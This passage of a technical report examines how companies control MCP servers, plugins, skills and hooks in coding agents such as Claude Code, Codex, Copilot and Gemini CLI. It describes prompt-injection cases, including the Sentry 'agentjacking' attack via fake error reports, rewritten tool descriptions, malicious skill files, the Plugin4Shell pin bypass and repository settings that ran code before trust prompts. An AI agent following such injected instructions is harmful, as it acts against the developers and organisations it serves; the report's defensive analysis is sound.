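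| Codex (June 2026) | Name together with a command or URL | Users choose their servers | None described for servers |
| Cursor (August 2026) | Full command line or URL, with wildcards | Users choose their servers | None described for servers |
| Gemini CLI system settings (August 2026) | Name | Users can add servers | Excludes servers by name |
| Gemini CLI admin controls (May 2026) | Name, with the URL set by the administrator | MCP is off until an administrator enables it | Covers tools within a server |

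The effect of an empty allowlist varies by tool. In Codex and in Copilot's managed settings, it blocks every server. In Claude Code, it blocks all except the organisation's own servers and some built-in ones. In Gemini CLI's admin controls, described in Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls*, an empty allowlist imposes no restriction once an administrator has enabled MCP, and the developer's own configuration applies. Emptying that list can therefore allow servers it had blocked, but an administrator can block all servers with the separate MCP switch.

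The way Claude Code treats names is another trap. A name entry applies to remote servers only if the allowlist contains no URL entries, and to local servers only if it contains no command entries. If a list allows the name `github` and one exact command, local servers must match the command, but a remote server at any address can still load if a developer names it `github`. Adding a single URL entry closes this gap for all remote servers.

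By default, Claude Code merges allowlists from every settings file, including the developer's own. An administrator must set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to stop developers from adding entries. The setting that locks permission rules has a similar name but does not affect the server list. Denylists always merge, so a developer can block more servers but cannot unblock one.

Gemini CLI's allowlist matches servers by name, so Google tells administrators to also define each approved server centrally in system settings. If a developer defines another server under the same name, Gemini CLI uses the central definition. The allowlist is still needed to stop developers from adding servers under new names.

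With admin controls, the administrator's entry supplies the URL, and Gemini CLI discards any local command, arguments and environment variables. The developer's configuration must still contain a server with the same name as the entry, so developers choose which approved servers to use. If the administrator sets the optional `trust` field to `true`, Gemini CLI runs the server's tools without asking the user, so the administrator makes both the first and third decisions in the issue-tracker example with one entry.

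### When the client cannot fetch the list

A policy stored on a server raises the same question as a hook that calls one: what happens when the client cannot reach it?

VS Code 1.145 and later keeps the last restriction it received from Copilot's registry policy if a later update fails. If the first fetch fails, VS Code has no stored restriction to apply, so the registry policy restricts nothing. Signing out or switching accounts clears the stored copy. Microsoft therefore recommends a device policy, which does not depend on contacting GitHub, for restrictions that must always apply.

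In June 2026, Codex behaved much the same for requirements that a company managed through OpenAI's service. It used a valid stored copy if it had one and otherwise tried to fetch the requirements. If the fetch failed, it continued without them. Requirements installed on the machine still applied, so a company could store its server list there.

Amp fails closed, so a machine that cannot reach the registry blocks every MCP server it would start. This keeps the policy in force during a registry outage, but it also interrupts the work of developers who rely on those servers. If a company keeps its registry on a private network, all of its remote servers stay blocked because Amp checks them from its own website, which cannot reach the registry.

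Once Codex has a list, it disables the servers that do not match and still launches. OpenAI's *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml (#9101)*, the code change that introduced the restriction, describes blocking the launch as a rejected alternative. That choice seems reasonable, because one forbidden server in a configuration file would otherwise keep a developer from using the approved ones.

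### Developers with several seats or groups

A contractor may have Copilot seats from two clients, each with its own registry, but GitHub applies only one policy and one registry to each user. An enterprise's policy overrides those of its organisations. If a conflict remains, "Registry only" takes precedence over "Allow all". If that doesn't settle it, GitHub applies the most recently uploaded registry.

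Suppose both clients use "Registry only" at the same level, and only the first has approved `db-reader`. If the second client uploaded its registry last, the contractor cannot use `db-reader` even on the first client's code. If the first client then uploads its registry again, the contractor can use `db-reader` even on the second client's code. Neither administrator has made a mistake, and both may be unable to see the cause.

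It is unclear whether an enterprise's "Allow all" setting overrides "Registry only" in one of its organisations. GitHub considers the enterprise first, which suggests that it does, but GitHub also writes that "Registry only" always takes precedence. An organisation that relies on its own stricter policy should test this with a real account.

Copilot's managed settings avoid the problem by requiring a server to pass every layer of policy, so a second layer can remove servers from the allowed set but can't add any. An enterprise can, however, choose to mark its lists as overridable, which lets individual teams replace them.

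In Codex, an administrator can assign requirements to groups of users, but Codex applies only the first group that matches a developer. If that group has no server list, Codex does not take one from another matching group. A list meant for everyone has to appear in every group's requirements or in a file on the machine, which can fill in fields that the group's requirements leave unset.

### Servers that come with plugins or with the product

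Because plugins can include MCP servers, a list that covered only the developer's own configuration would miss some.

Claude Code checks plugin servers against the allowlist like any other server. If a company deploys `managed-mcp.json`, Claude Code loads only the servers in that file and a few exceptions, so plugin servers do not load. If the company instead sets `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` for MCP, developers cannot add servers directly, but plugin servers still load. This suits a company that reviews plugins and distributes them through its own marketplace.

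Gemini CLI calls its bundles extensions. Its admin allowlist also filters the servers they contain, according to skeshive (2026), who proposed this change to the code. In Codex, a plugin determines how its servers start, and the user can turn them off or limit their tools. OpenAI's description of the approved list does not mention plugin servers, so a company that relies on the list should test it with a plugin installed.

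Claude Code exempts some servers from its allowlist by design, so the list is not a complete inventory of what an agent can use. The allowlist does not apply to the connection to a developer's editor or to Claude in Chrome, which works with the web browser. Servers that run inside the application that started the session are exempt from both the allowlist and the denylist. These include the connectors that Anthropic's desktop app supplies to its own sessions. An administrator controls those connectors through the organisation's claude.ai settings.

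An update can also change which servers are exempt from the allowlist. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked every server in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowlist, if there was one. It now skips this check for most of them because the administrator put them in the file. Some companies had used the allowlist to keep some of these servers from loading for certain users. After the update, those servers start without a prompt or notice, so Anthropic advises adding them to the denylist before updating.

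### Checking that a list is in force

Microsoft warns that seeing a policy value in VS Code's diagnostics does not prove that every harness enforces it. It recommends testing one approved workflow and one harmless action that the policy should block, and checking what runs instead of relying on the agent's reply.

Anthropic suggests testing `managed-mcp.json` in Claude Code by listing the loaded servers and then trying to add one at a made-up address. Claude Code should refuse before it contacts the address. A useful test for an ordinary allowlist is to add a harmless server with an approved name but a different command or URL. If that server loads, the list is checking only names.

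Developers may need a warning before a new policy takes effect, because Claude Code drops a blocked server from the list of servers without a message, even if the developer had already configured it. The developer may then spend time looking for a fault. To find out beforehand who would be affected, administrators can have Claude Code log the servers and tools that people use. The log records servers by name, so two developers' entries for `github` may refer to different servers.

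## What approval says about the code that later runs

In the database server example, a company approved version 1.4.2 of the package `@acme/db-reader`. A developer who sees the server on the approved list may conclude that Acme published it, that version 1.4.2 will run, that somebody reviewed the code, or that the server is safe to use. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Control of an account or a web domain is evidence of who published a server. A checksum can show which version of the server it is. To show that somebody reviewed the server, a company needs a record of which files the reviewer examined and what they looked for. Safety is the hardest claim to support because it depends on the company's setup as well as the code. For example, a server can do more harm if the agent using it can also run shell commands.

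### What the official MCP Registry checks

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* (copy of July 2026) describes the official catalogue of publicly accessible servers, the MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP support. Each entry is a `server.json` file that gives the server's name, location, description and instructions for starting it. The server's code is stored outside the Registry, in a package registry such as npm or PyPI or, for a remote server, on the operator's machines. When the Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) described its contents as "self-reported information" from the servers' maintainers. The Registry was still a preview in November 2026.

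A server's name starts with a GitHub account or a domain, as in `io.github.username/server` or `com.example/server`, and the publisher must prove control of that account or domain. Only somebody who controls `acme.com` can list a server as `com.acme/db-reader`. Developers cannot tell from this check whether `acme.com` belongs to the company they have in mind, and the owner of a similar-looking domain would also pass it.

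The Registry also checks, to varying degrees, that the publisher has a connection to the software behind the entry. The table combines Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* with the project's rules for remote servers.

| How the publisher distributes the server | What the Registry checks |
| :- | :- |
| npm package | The package's own `package.json` contains the server's Registry name |
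| PyPI or NuGet package | The package's README contains the name, which may be in a hidden comment |
| Container image | The image has a label with the name |
| MCPB bundle (a server packed into one file) | The download address contains "mcp", and the entry includes a SHA-256 checksum |
| Remote server | The publisher controls the server's name. The Registry does not check who controls the address |

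Only someone who can publish Acme's npm package can add a Registry name to it, so a stranger cannot list that package as their own server. They could still copy the code into a new package and list that. For MCPB bundles, the Registry requires a checksum but does not check it against the file, which clients do before installation.

Remote servers get the weakest check. Model Context Protocol warns (copy of November 2026) that the owner of `example.com` can list a server whose address is on a different domain, and that several publishers can list the same address, possibly with different settings. A company that copies entries into a private registry should therefore look them up by name and version and confirm separately that the address belongs to the publisher.

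According to Model Context Protocol, nobody can change a Registry entry's metadata after publication, and each new version needs a new version string. But the Registry cannot prevent changes to the software that the entry points to. The label "latest" can also be misleading, because the Registry applies it to a version whose string it cannot parse in the usual numbered format, even if that version would otherwise sort before the numbered releases.

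The Registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and the marketplaces that reuse its data. Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but not servers with known vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove a server, they normally set its status to "deleted" and leave the entry readable. A private registry that copied the entry earlier will keep offering the server unless it checks for that status. The project expects such copies to update perhaps once an hour.

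The project intends the Registry as a source for marketplaces and private registries, and does not want harnesses to read it directly. For Copilot's "Registry only" policy, GitHub suggested self-hosting a copy of the open-source Registry. The Registry's maintainers say they did not design its code for self-hosting and cannot support anyone who tries, so a company that follows GitHub's suggestion has to maintain the copy itself.

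### Changes after approval

Even if the company checked everything it could about `db-reader` on the day it approved the server, the software can still change later in several ways.

The most visible change is a new release. npm does not let a publisher overwrite a released version, so a fixed version number identifies an npm package well, though not the other packages it installs. A version label on a container image is weaker because the publisher can move it to a different image. The Registry also accepts a digest, a checksum of the image that no one can reassign.

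A new release from a maintainer's account may not come from the maintainer. Pillar Security describes a 2026 attack in which someone used a stolen access token to take over a GitHub project with about 32,000 stars. Within 45 minutes, the attacker had bypassed the main branch's protection rules to push changes, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious version of the project's editor extension. The extension contained code to make local coding agents collect and send out sensitive information. This attack used an extension marketplace, but an attacker with the publishing credentials for an MCP server could pass the same ownership checks as its real maintainer.

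The operator of a remote server can change its code without changing the address or the Registry entry. Customers can't pin a version unless the operator offers one, and even then they rely on the operator to run that version. A company that needs to know exactly which code runs has to host the server itself.

The text that describes the tools can change too. A tool's description guides when and how the model uses it. Acme could rewrite the description of `query_orders` to tell the model to include extra information from the project in every query. The tool's name would stay on the company's approved list, and the order lookup code would work as before. A checksum of the files would reveal the change if the server is local and the descriptions are part of its package. For a remote server, the company would have to save the descriptions at approval and compare them with the current ones each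 time the harness connects.

Some products watch for such changes. PolicyLayer, a company that grades about 32,000 servers, records when a server adds or removes tools or weakens its login requirements. It checks npm for new versions every ten minutes, and PyPI and GitHub every hour.

A product that uses hashes may still fail to detect a changed release, depending on what it hashes. GitHub publishes a code library that computes SHA-256 "fingerprints" for enforcing allowlists. In the library's examples, the input is either a remote server's address or a package's type and name, with no version. Versions 1.4.2 and 1.5.0 of `@acme/db-reader` would then have the same fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints would check only the package's type and name.

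Who maintains a server affects how likely these problems are. Bos (2026), in *Where the GitHub Copilot Extension Points Break Governance*, cites a 2025 report in which the security firm Endor Labs counted more than 10,000 MCP servers created in less than a year, 75% of them by individual developers. About 40% had no licence, and 82% used sensitive programming interfaces. These percentages do not measure how many servers are dangerous. A server that edits files has to use a sensitive interface, and a missing licence is mainly a legal problem. The share created by individuals is more relevant, since one person may lose interest or lose control of an account. Bos suspects that many servers installed in 2025 no longer have a maintainer.

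### Hostile text from an unchanged server

A trustworthy server can pass on hostile text even if its code never changes. If the orders in Acme's database include a comment field, any customer can write text that `query_orders` will later return to the model.

In June 2026, the security firm Tenet Security reported a case of this kind and called it "agentjacking". It involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Developers connect their agents to Sentry's MCP server and ask them to fix the errors. Many of these reports come from website visitors' browsers, so the key for submitting them has to be public, and Sentry documents it as safe to include in a web page. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that anyone with the key could submit a false report containing instructions that looked like Sentry's own repair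 advice. Neither the model nor the harness could distinguish these instructions from Sentry's advice, and the agents ran the commands with the developer's access rights.

The Sentry server was genuine and returned the reports it had received, as it should. A company could have confirmed its publisher, pinned its version and reviewed every line of its code, and the attack would still have worked. Limiting the server to read-only tools would not have helped either, because the hostile text arrived through a tool that reads error reports.

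Tenet reports an 85% success rate in tests on more than 100 real targets, with agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster gives no separate rate for each agent and does not mention their permission settings, so the figure is of little use for estimating a particular company's risk. A developer who has to approve each shell command has a chance to notice a strange one. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that accepted such reports. An attack on one of them would also need a developer whose agent reads the reports and can run commands.

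In Tenet's tests, agents still acted on untrusted data after being told to ignore it. A hook on the shell tool could block some of the resulting commands, but the command does not show where the instruction came from, which was also a limit of Bagmar and Saraf's hook. A company could instead have a session without shell access read the error reports and propose a fix, which a developer checks before another session applies it. Recording who can write to the data that each approved server returns also helps.

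### Plugins pinned to a commit

Plugins need at least as much care as the servers they can contain. A marketplace entry tells the harness where to fetch a plugin, often from a Git repository. The entry can pin the plugin to one commit so that it doesn't change after review. A commit is a recorded state of the repository, which Git identifies by a 40-character hash of its contents.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, disclosed that pinning had not worked reliably in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but did not verify that the files they received came from it. Git can interpret a commit's identifier as a reference to something else, and whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make it do so. The agent then installed different files and treated the pin as satisfied. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit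 but had the same kind of flaw in how it selected the files to install.

After fetching the plugin, the agent has to check which commit the files belong to and stop if it is not the pinned one. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes adding this missing check as a one-line fix.

The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a maintainer's stolen account and a repository that has changed owners as ways this could happen. The attack can work even if the marketplace is honest and its review thorough. AIR calls it "zero-click" because the agent can install the replacement without any action by the developer. In terms of the four claims, the flaw let the installed version differ from the approved one, so the review might not describe the code on the machine.

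AIR argues that only the agents' developers can fully fix the flaw, because the agent interprets the pin. A marketplace can stop the version of the flaw that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting only plugins from hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes, which AIR says effectively means GitHub. If so, plugins hosted on GitHub were exposed mainly through Gemini CLI, and fewer agents were at real risk than AIR's title suggests. AIR writes "millions of agents affected" in the title but calls them vulnerable in the text.

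AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. The table shows what is known of their fixes. Most of this information comes from Digital Matters, which checked the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | State of the fix | Basis |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June. The release notes do not mention it |
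| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported as of 27 September | Digital Matters found no such change in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google told AIR on 4 August that the product is deprecated. It had moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Companies could easily have missed the fixes. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that many security scanners use to find vulnerable software, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Administrators who use release notes to decide which updates are urgent had no reason to hurry with Claude Code 2.1.179. The current releases of Claude Code and Codex are much newer than the fixed versions, so they include the check.

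Users of Copilot should not rely on a pin alone until GitHub confirms a fix. A company can limit plugins to repositories on GitHub, or compare the installed files with the reviewed commit. Companies that still use Gemini CLI have a stronger reason to move away from it, because AIR says limiting hosts does not prevent the Gemini version of the flaw.

### How much is known about malicious skills

AIR presents Plugin4Shell as the third in a series of its findings. In the first, it published a malicious skill that became popular and gave the company control of more than 26,000 agents. In the second, AIR says 925 skills in use were "hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

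The second pair of figures is weak evidence of how often criminals hijack skills, because AIR does not specify in its summary who took over the repositories, or whether "affected" means that an agent ran hostile code or only that it had one of the skills installed. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that companies using them were not exposed to Plugin4Shell. The company benefits if readers consider public marketplaces unsafe, though that does not make the figures wrong.

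Once an agent has loaded a malicious skill, it often follows the skill's instructions. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises an August 2026 experiment in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files. The files covered 11 of the attacker goals in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. Success rates varied by agent, but most attacks succeeded on both Gemini CLI (95.5% to 96.1%) and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba (71.6% to 74.0%).

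These rates apply only when a malicious skill is already on the machine, and the chance of installing one depends on how common they are. Suppose one public skill in 1,000 is malicious and a developer installs 20 at random. The chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, so in a company with 500 such developers, about ten would have a malicious skill. Halving the number of malicious skills would nearly halve the number of affected developers, while switching from an agent that follows 96% of malicious skills to one that follows 72% would reduce successful attacks by only a quarter.

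A reviewer cannot examine a skill as if it were only code, because its instructions are ordinary sentences and the harm may depend on how a model interprets them. GitHub's `gh skill` command installs skills from any public repository. GitHub does not verify these skills and warns users that they "may contain prompt injections, hidden instructions, or malicious scripts".

A single malicious package may also come to reach more products. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for bundling skills and MCP server settings. The format lets a company review one bundle for several products, but it also lets an attacker target several products with one bundle.

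### Which claim each remedy supports

Companies have several ways to strengthen an approval, and most of them support only one or two of the four claims.

| Remedy | Who published it | Which version runs | Whether somebody reviewed it | Whether it is safe |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Checking a hash after download | No | Yes | Only if the reviewer recorded the hash | No |
| Checking a signature | Yes, while the publisher controls the key | Shows that the signed files are unaltered, but accepts any signed release | No | No |
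| Installing from a private mirror | No | Yes, if the mirror keeps releases fixed | Only if somebody reviews each release first | No |
| Approving again after each change | No | Yes, if the new version cannot run before approval | Keeps the review up to date | In part |
| Reviewing before listing | Sometimes | Only at the time of the review | Yes | In part |

A hash is useful only if the harness compares it with the files, and the four agents skipped that step. For an MCPB bundle, the publisher supplies the hash, so a match shows that the download is the file the publisher listed. The reviewer has to record the hash separately to show that the download is also the file the company reviewed.

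`gh skill` had better version controls than Copilot CLI when Bos compared them in May 2026. It can pin a skill to a commit, and it records a hash of the skill's folder to detect later changes. It can also pin to a tag, but Bos considers that unsafe because a repository's owner can normally move a tag to another commit. Publishers can prevent this by making a release immutable, which stops even the repository's administrators from rewriting it.

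A signature is better evidence of who published code than a name is, but attackers can misuse signing keys just as they can other credentials. In the attack that Pillar Security describes, the malicious extension came from the project's real account. A signature would have exposed it only if the attacker could not reach the signing key. If the release system signs everything it builds, an attacker who controls that system gets a valid signature.

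A private mirror is a company's own copy of approved packages. It continues to offer version 1.4.2 of `db-reader` after Acme releases 1.5.0, and it protects the company if somebody deletes or replaces the original. But security fixes also have to wait until somebody adds them. A mirror cannot hold a remote server if the server's operator does not provide the code.

Approving a server again after each change addresses the problem most directly, but a monitor that checks for new releases every hour would have been slow for the compromised LiteLLM package, whose malicious versions spread widely in under three hours. It is safer for the harness to keep using the old version until somebody approves the new one. A company that uses 50 servers, each with a release every two weeks, would then have 1,300 releases a year to approve. Reviewers could approve small fixes quickly and spend more time on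 new tools, rewritten descriptions and changes in what a server can access.

An approval can also become outdated when someone discovers a flaw in software that hasn't changed. In May 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, which alerts developers to vulnerable dependencies, did not cover skills, MCP servers or Copilot CLI plugins. The official Registry does not remove vulnerable servers, so a company needs another way to follow security announcements for the tools on its approved list.

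The value of a review before listing depends on what the reviewer looked for. Stacklok's curated registry of MCP servers, ToolHive, combines manual review with automated checks that are repeated regularly. Its "Verified" tier sets minimums for signs of community support, including GitHub stars and the number of maintainers. These can help identify abandoned projects, but they are poor evidence of safety. AIR's malicious skill became popular, and the project in Pillar Security's account had about 32,000 stars.

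Microsoft's Agent Package Manager (APM) combines several of these remedies. It installs skills, plugins, hooks and MCP servers from Git repositories and records the commit and a content hash for each one. It also scans packages for hidden characters. A company can write a policy that teams may tighten but not relax. Bos considers APM the best thought-out of the systems he examined.

APM's defaults are more permissive, however. A new installation has no policy and lets packages run their own scripts. If APM can't reach the company's policy and the machine has no stored copy, by default it issues a warning and continues without a policy. When APM adds an MCP server, it writes the server into the settings file of each agent it finds, without checking those agents' registries. The agents' own allowlists then have to block the server when it starts.

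### Marketplace controls for Copilot CLI

Such controls can change quickly. In May 2026, any Copilot CLI user could add any GitHub repository with the right catalogue file as a plugin marketplace. Bos compared this with npm around 2014. By November, GitHub had addressed some of the gaps he described.

| Gap in May 2026 | Later state |
| :- | :- |
| An organisation could not restrict which marketplaces its developers add | GitHub offers `strictKnownMarketplaces` to limit them (November) |
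| The install command could not pin a plugin to a version | GitHub's reference describes pinned installations (September), but there was no reported fix for Plugin4Shell |
| An organisation could not require signed plugins or verified publishers | Not among the controls GitHub added in November |
| GitHub kept no record of which plugins developers had installed | Enterprises with managed user accounts can send records of agent activity to Microsoft Agent 365 (November) |
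| Nobody reviewed a marketplace's plugins before listing | An organisation can restrict developers to a marketplace that it reviews itself |

The September entry shows why a company should test a control as well as read its documentation. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's reference describes pinned plugins as unaffected when somebody rewrites the repository's history or moves a branch. Plugin4Shell shows that this description is wrong for any version of Copilot that lacks the check.

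The records in Agent 365 cover prompts, responses and tool calls, so they can help an investigator find out what an agent did, which is a different problem from the one Bos raised. An organisation that wants a list of installed plugins may still have to collect it from developers' machines. The records can also contain source code or passwords, so the organisation has to decide who may read them.

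KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes another setting from November, `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, which has the same name as the Claude Code setting. It blocks skills, custom agents, hooks, MCP servers and executable extensions that a user or project has added directly, but still allows those from plugins and managed settings. An administrator can apply it to any or all of these five categories. The setting also covers extensions included in a repository. In May, these started as soon as a developer opened Copilot CLI in the repository's folder.

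The setting's name can give administrators too much confidence. GitHub points out that it does not limit where plugins come from, so a developer could still add an unknown marketplace and install an MCP server as part of a plugin. To prevent that, the company also needs `strictKnownMarketplaces`. Both settings are off by default. KBY Technologies recommends turning on the plugin-only setting for MCP servers and executable extensions first, and leaving skills and hooks open until the company knows how its teams use them. It makes sense to start with programs that run on the developer's machine, but hooks run programs there too, so a company that delays restricting hooks should at least find out which ones its developers have installed.

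## Who can change the settings, and how repositories have used them to run code

Settings such as `strictKnownMarketplaces`, hooks and server lists restrict developers only if developers cannot edit them. Whether these controls meet Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof therefore depends on who can write to the settings files. For a coding agent, that includes anyone whose repository a developer opens.

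### Who can write the configuration

Anthropic lists seven places where Claude Code looks for hooks (November 2026). The table groups them by who writes them. It also includes the agent, which has no settings file of its own but can edit other people's.

| Writer | Where the hooks are | When they apply |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Administrator | Managed settings | In every session the policy reaches |
| Developer | `~/.claude/settings.json` or a project's `.claude/settings.local.json` | In all projects, or in that one |
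| Repository author | The project's `.claude/settings.json` | In that project |
| Plugin author | `hooks/hooks.json` in the plugin | While the plugin is enabled |
| Author of a skill or subagent | The top of its file | For the rest of the session once the skill is in use, or while the subagent runs |
| The agent | Any of these files that the developer's account can change | As for the file it edits |

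Claude Code treats the two settings files in a project folder differently. Anthropic explains that permission rules in the local file can allow actions without workspace trust, because the file belongs to the developer. If the repository supplies that file, Claude Code still requires trust. Otherwise, a repository's author could avoid the trust step by giving a settings file the local file's name.

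### How Claude Code combines the layers

For most settings, an administrator's value replaces the developer's, but hooks from different files are combined. The `disableAllHooks` setting turns off hooks and any custom status line, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. If a developer sets it, the managed hooks still run. Only an administrator can turn those off, by using the same setting in the managed settings.

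Because hooks accumulate, the company's hooks run alongside those from repositories and plugins. An administrator can use `allowManagedHooksOnly` to block hooks from the developer's settings, the project and plugins, except for plugins that the managed settings force on. It also limits a few other settings, such as the status line, to managed values because they can start programs too. Teams then lose the useful hooks in their repositories, such as one that formats code after each edit, unless the company adopts them.

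A company can deliver managed settings in several ways. Anthropic's *Managed settings*, which covers features up to version 2.1.331, ranks them in this order:

1. settings from Anthropic's servers or the company's own gateway;
2. a profile or registry policy from mobile device management (MDM), the software companies use to configure their computers;
3. a `managed-settings.json` file on the machine;
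4. a part of the Windows registry that the user can edit.

By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that sets anything and ignores the rest, apart from a few settings. Suppose a security team installs a file on every machine with a hook that blocks pushes to main. If a colleague later sets a default model in Anthropic's web console, which ranks higher, Claude Code stops reading the hook from the file and shows no warning. Since version 2.1.242, the `/status` command has listed the sources it skipped.

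The exceptions include the MCP denylist (from version 2.1.273), but Anthropic does not list hooks among them. An administrator can instead set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"`, which combines the first three sources. Hooks and allow rules from the lower ones then become part of the policy, so Anthropic recommends this only if administrators control every source.

Claude Code refuses to start if the policy file is not valid JSON. But if the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator-controlled source supplies a policy, sessions start without one. An administrator who makes the file readable only by the root account, perhaps to protect it, can therefore switch the policy off for everyone. Developers should be able to read the file but not write to it.

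### How Codex combines the layers

*Codex CLI Enterprise Deployment* (2026) describes similar layers in Codex 0.116.0, where settings come from the cloud, MDM profiles, system files and repositories. Administrators use `requirements.toml` for rules that users must not override.

Codex also loads hooks from every active layer, according to OpenAI (May 2026). Users can turn off their own hooks in Codex's hook menu, but not those from `requirements.toml`. Setting `hooks = true` in that file keeps managed hooks running even for people who have disabled hooks. The setting `allow_managed_hooks_only` skips hooks from users, projects, sessions and plugins, much like its counterpart in Claude Code.

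Codex does not deliver the scripts that managed hooks run, so the company installs them separately in a folder that the administrator specifies. Developers who can write to that folder can change what a hook does without touching the locked settings.

### Sessions and machines that a policy does not reach

Managed settings apply to only some Claude Code sessions. The table summarises the main cases in Anthropic's documentation. Cowork, a feature of the Claude Desktop app, runs on Claude Code.

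| Where the session runs | Policy stored on the device | Settings from Anthropic's servers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal, editor or the desktop app's Code tab | Applies unless a higher source replaces it | Apply if Claude Code can fetch them |
| Anthropic's cloud | Does not apply | Apply |
| A company's self-hosted cloud environment | The file in the environment's image applies, by default only if the server sends no policy | Apply |
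| Cowork on the user's machine | Applies by default | Do not apply |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's machines | Does not apply | Do not apply |

A hook that a company distributes only through MDM therefore does not run in Anthropic's cloud sessions. These sessions also do not read the developer's home folder, so a copy placed there would not run either.

Automated jobs can also miss a company's settings. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that an API key from the Claude Console belongs to a different organisation from the company's Team or Enterprise account, so a build job that uses such a key does not receive that account's settings. The company can give the job a token from the right organisation or install a settings file on the build machine.

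On machines that the company does not manage, Anthropic says, server settings are "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and users can bypass them without administrator rights. Even if nobody tries to bypass them, the first session on a new machine may start before the settings arrive, and it continues without them if the download fails. With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, Claude Code exits instead, so nobody can start it when Anthropic's server is unreachable. Sessions that never fetch these settings, such as those that use another provider's API, still start.

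Hooks sent from the server also need the developer's approval in an interactive session, because they run commands on the developer's machine. If the developer declines, Claude Code exits. Non-interactive runs cannot show the approval dialog, so they apply the hooks for that run without approval.

Developers with administrator rights on their own machines can edit the managed settings. Anthropic notes that MDM tools can reinstall the policy on a schedule, which limits how long an edit lasts. A `ConfigChange` hook can log edits to the settings file but not block them. In Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, even an ordinary user can write to the managed settings folder. Administrators can set Claude Code to read the Windows policy there too.

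### Settings files that ran a stranger's commands

Command hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's access rights. A repository whose settings file defines either one therefore contains executable code, even if the file looks like harmless configuration.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code that follow from this, each involving the workspace trust dialog. Check Point, the security firm where Donenfeld and Vanunu work, published the findings on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws.

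| What the repository controlled | Which consent step failed | Reported | Fixed | Public record |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hooks | The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", but after the developer accepted, hooks ran without another prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | GitHub advisory, 29 August 2025 |
| MCP servers | The repository could approve its own servers, which started before the developer answered the dialog | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 |
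| The address for API requests | Claude Code sent requests, with the developer's API key, before the developer answered the dialog | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 |

Donenfeld and Vanunu call the flaws critical but give no severity scores. A hostile hook ran if the developer accepted the dialog, while the other two flaws only required the developer to start Claude Code in the folder.

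Hooks and MCP servers gave an attacker control of one machine, while a stolen API key could let the attacker read or delete files that a whole team shared in an Anthropic workspace, or run up charges.

Anthropic fixed the MCP and API flaws by making Claude Code wait until the developer accepts the dialog before it starts any server or sends any request. This works whether or not the developer reads the dialog carefully. For hooks, Anthropic rewrote the warning. A repository's hooks could still run after the developer accepted, so this fix depends on the developer understanding the new text. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that the same was still true of MCP servers in May 2026.

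A malicious settings file can arrive in a pull request, in a public project that looks useful, or through a colleague's compromised account. Reviewers may miss it because they tend to treat such files as metadata. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend reviewing configuration changes as strictly as source code changes.

### Commands that ran before the trust prompt

The code-analysis company Sonar found two more ways in which opening a folder could run code. Nizry recorded what Claude Code did before it showed the dialog and found that it ran `git status` (*Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*). That command is normally harmless, but Git reads a configuration file inside the project, and that file can name other programs for Git to start. An attacker who supplied the folder could therefore have Git run a malicious program before the developer had agreed to anything.

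Version 2.0.34 stopped running `git status` before the dialog. Version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before it, and Nizry found that the configuration could make one of them start a program too. Postponing one command at a time had the same weakness as a list of forbidden patterns in a hook, because it covered only the reported case.

Git does not copy that configuration file when a developer clones a repository, so the attacker would have had to supply the whole folder another way, such as in an archive.

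The second flaw had no such limit, because it used Claude Code's own project settings, which do come with a cloned repository. One setting names a script that supplies an API key, and Claude Code ran that script at startup. Anthropic had improved its warning about hooks in August, but a hook could also run before the dialog, too early for the warning to help.

Anthropic had fixed both flaws by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. Its fix for the separate API flaw that Check Point found came 12 days later, so until then a hostile repository could still steal an API key from a developer who had updated promptly.

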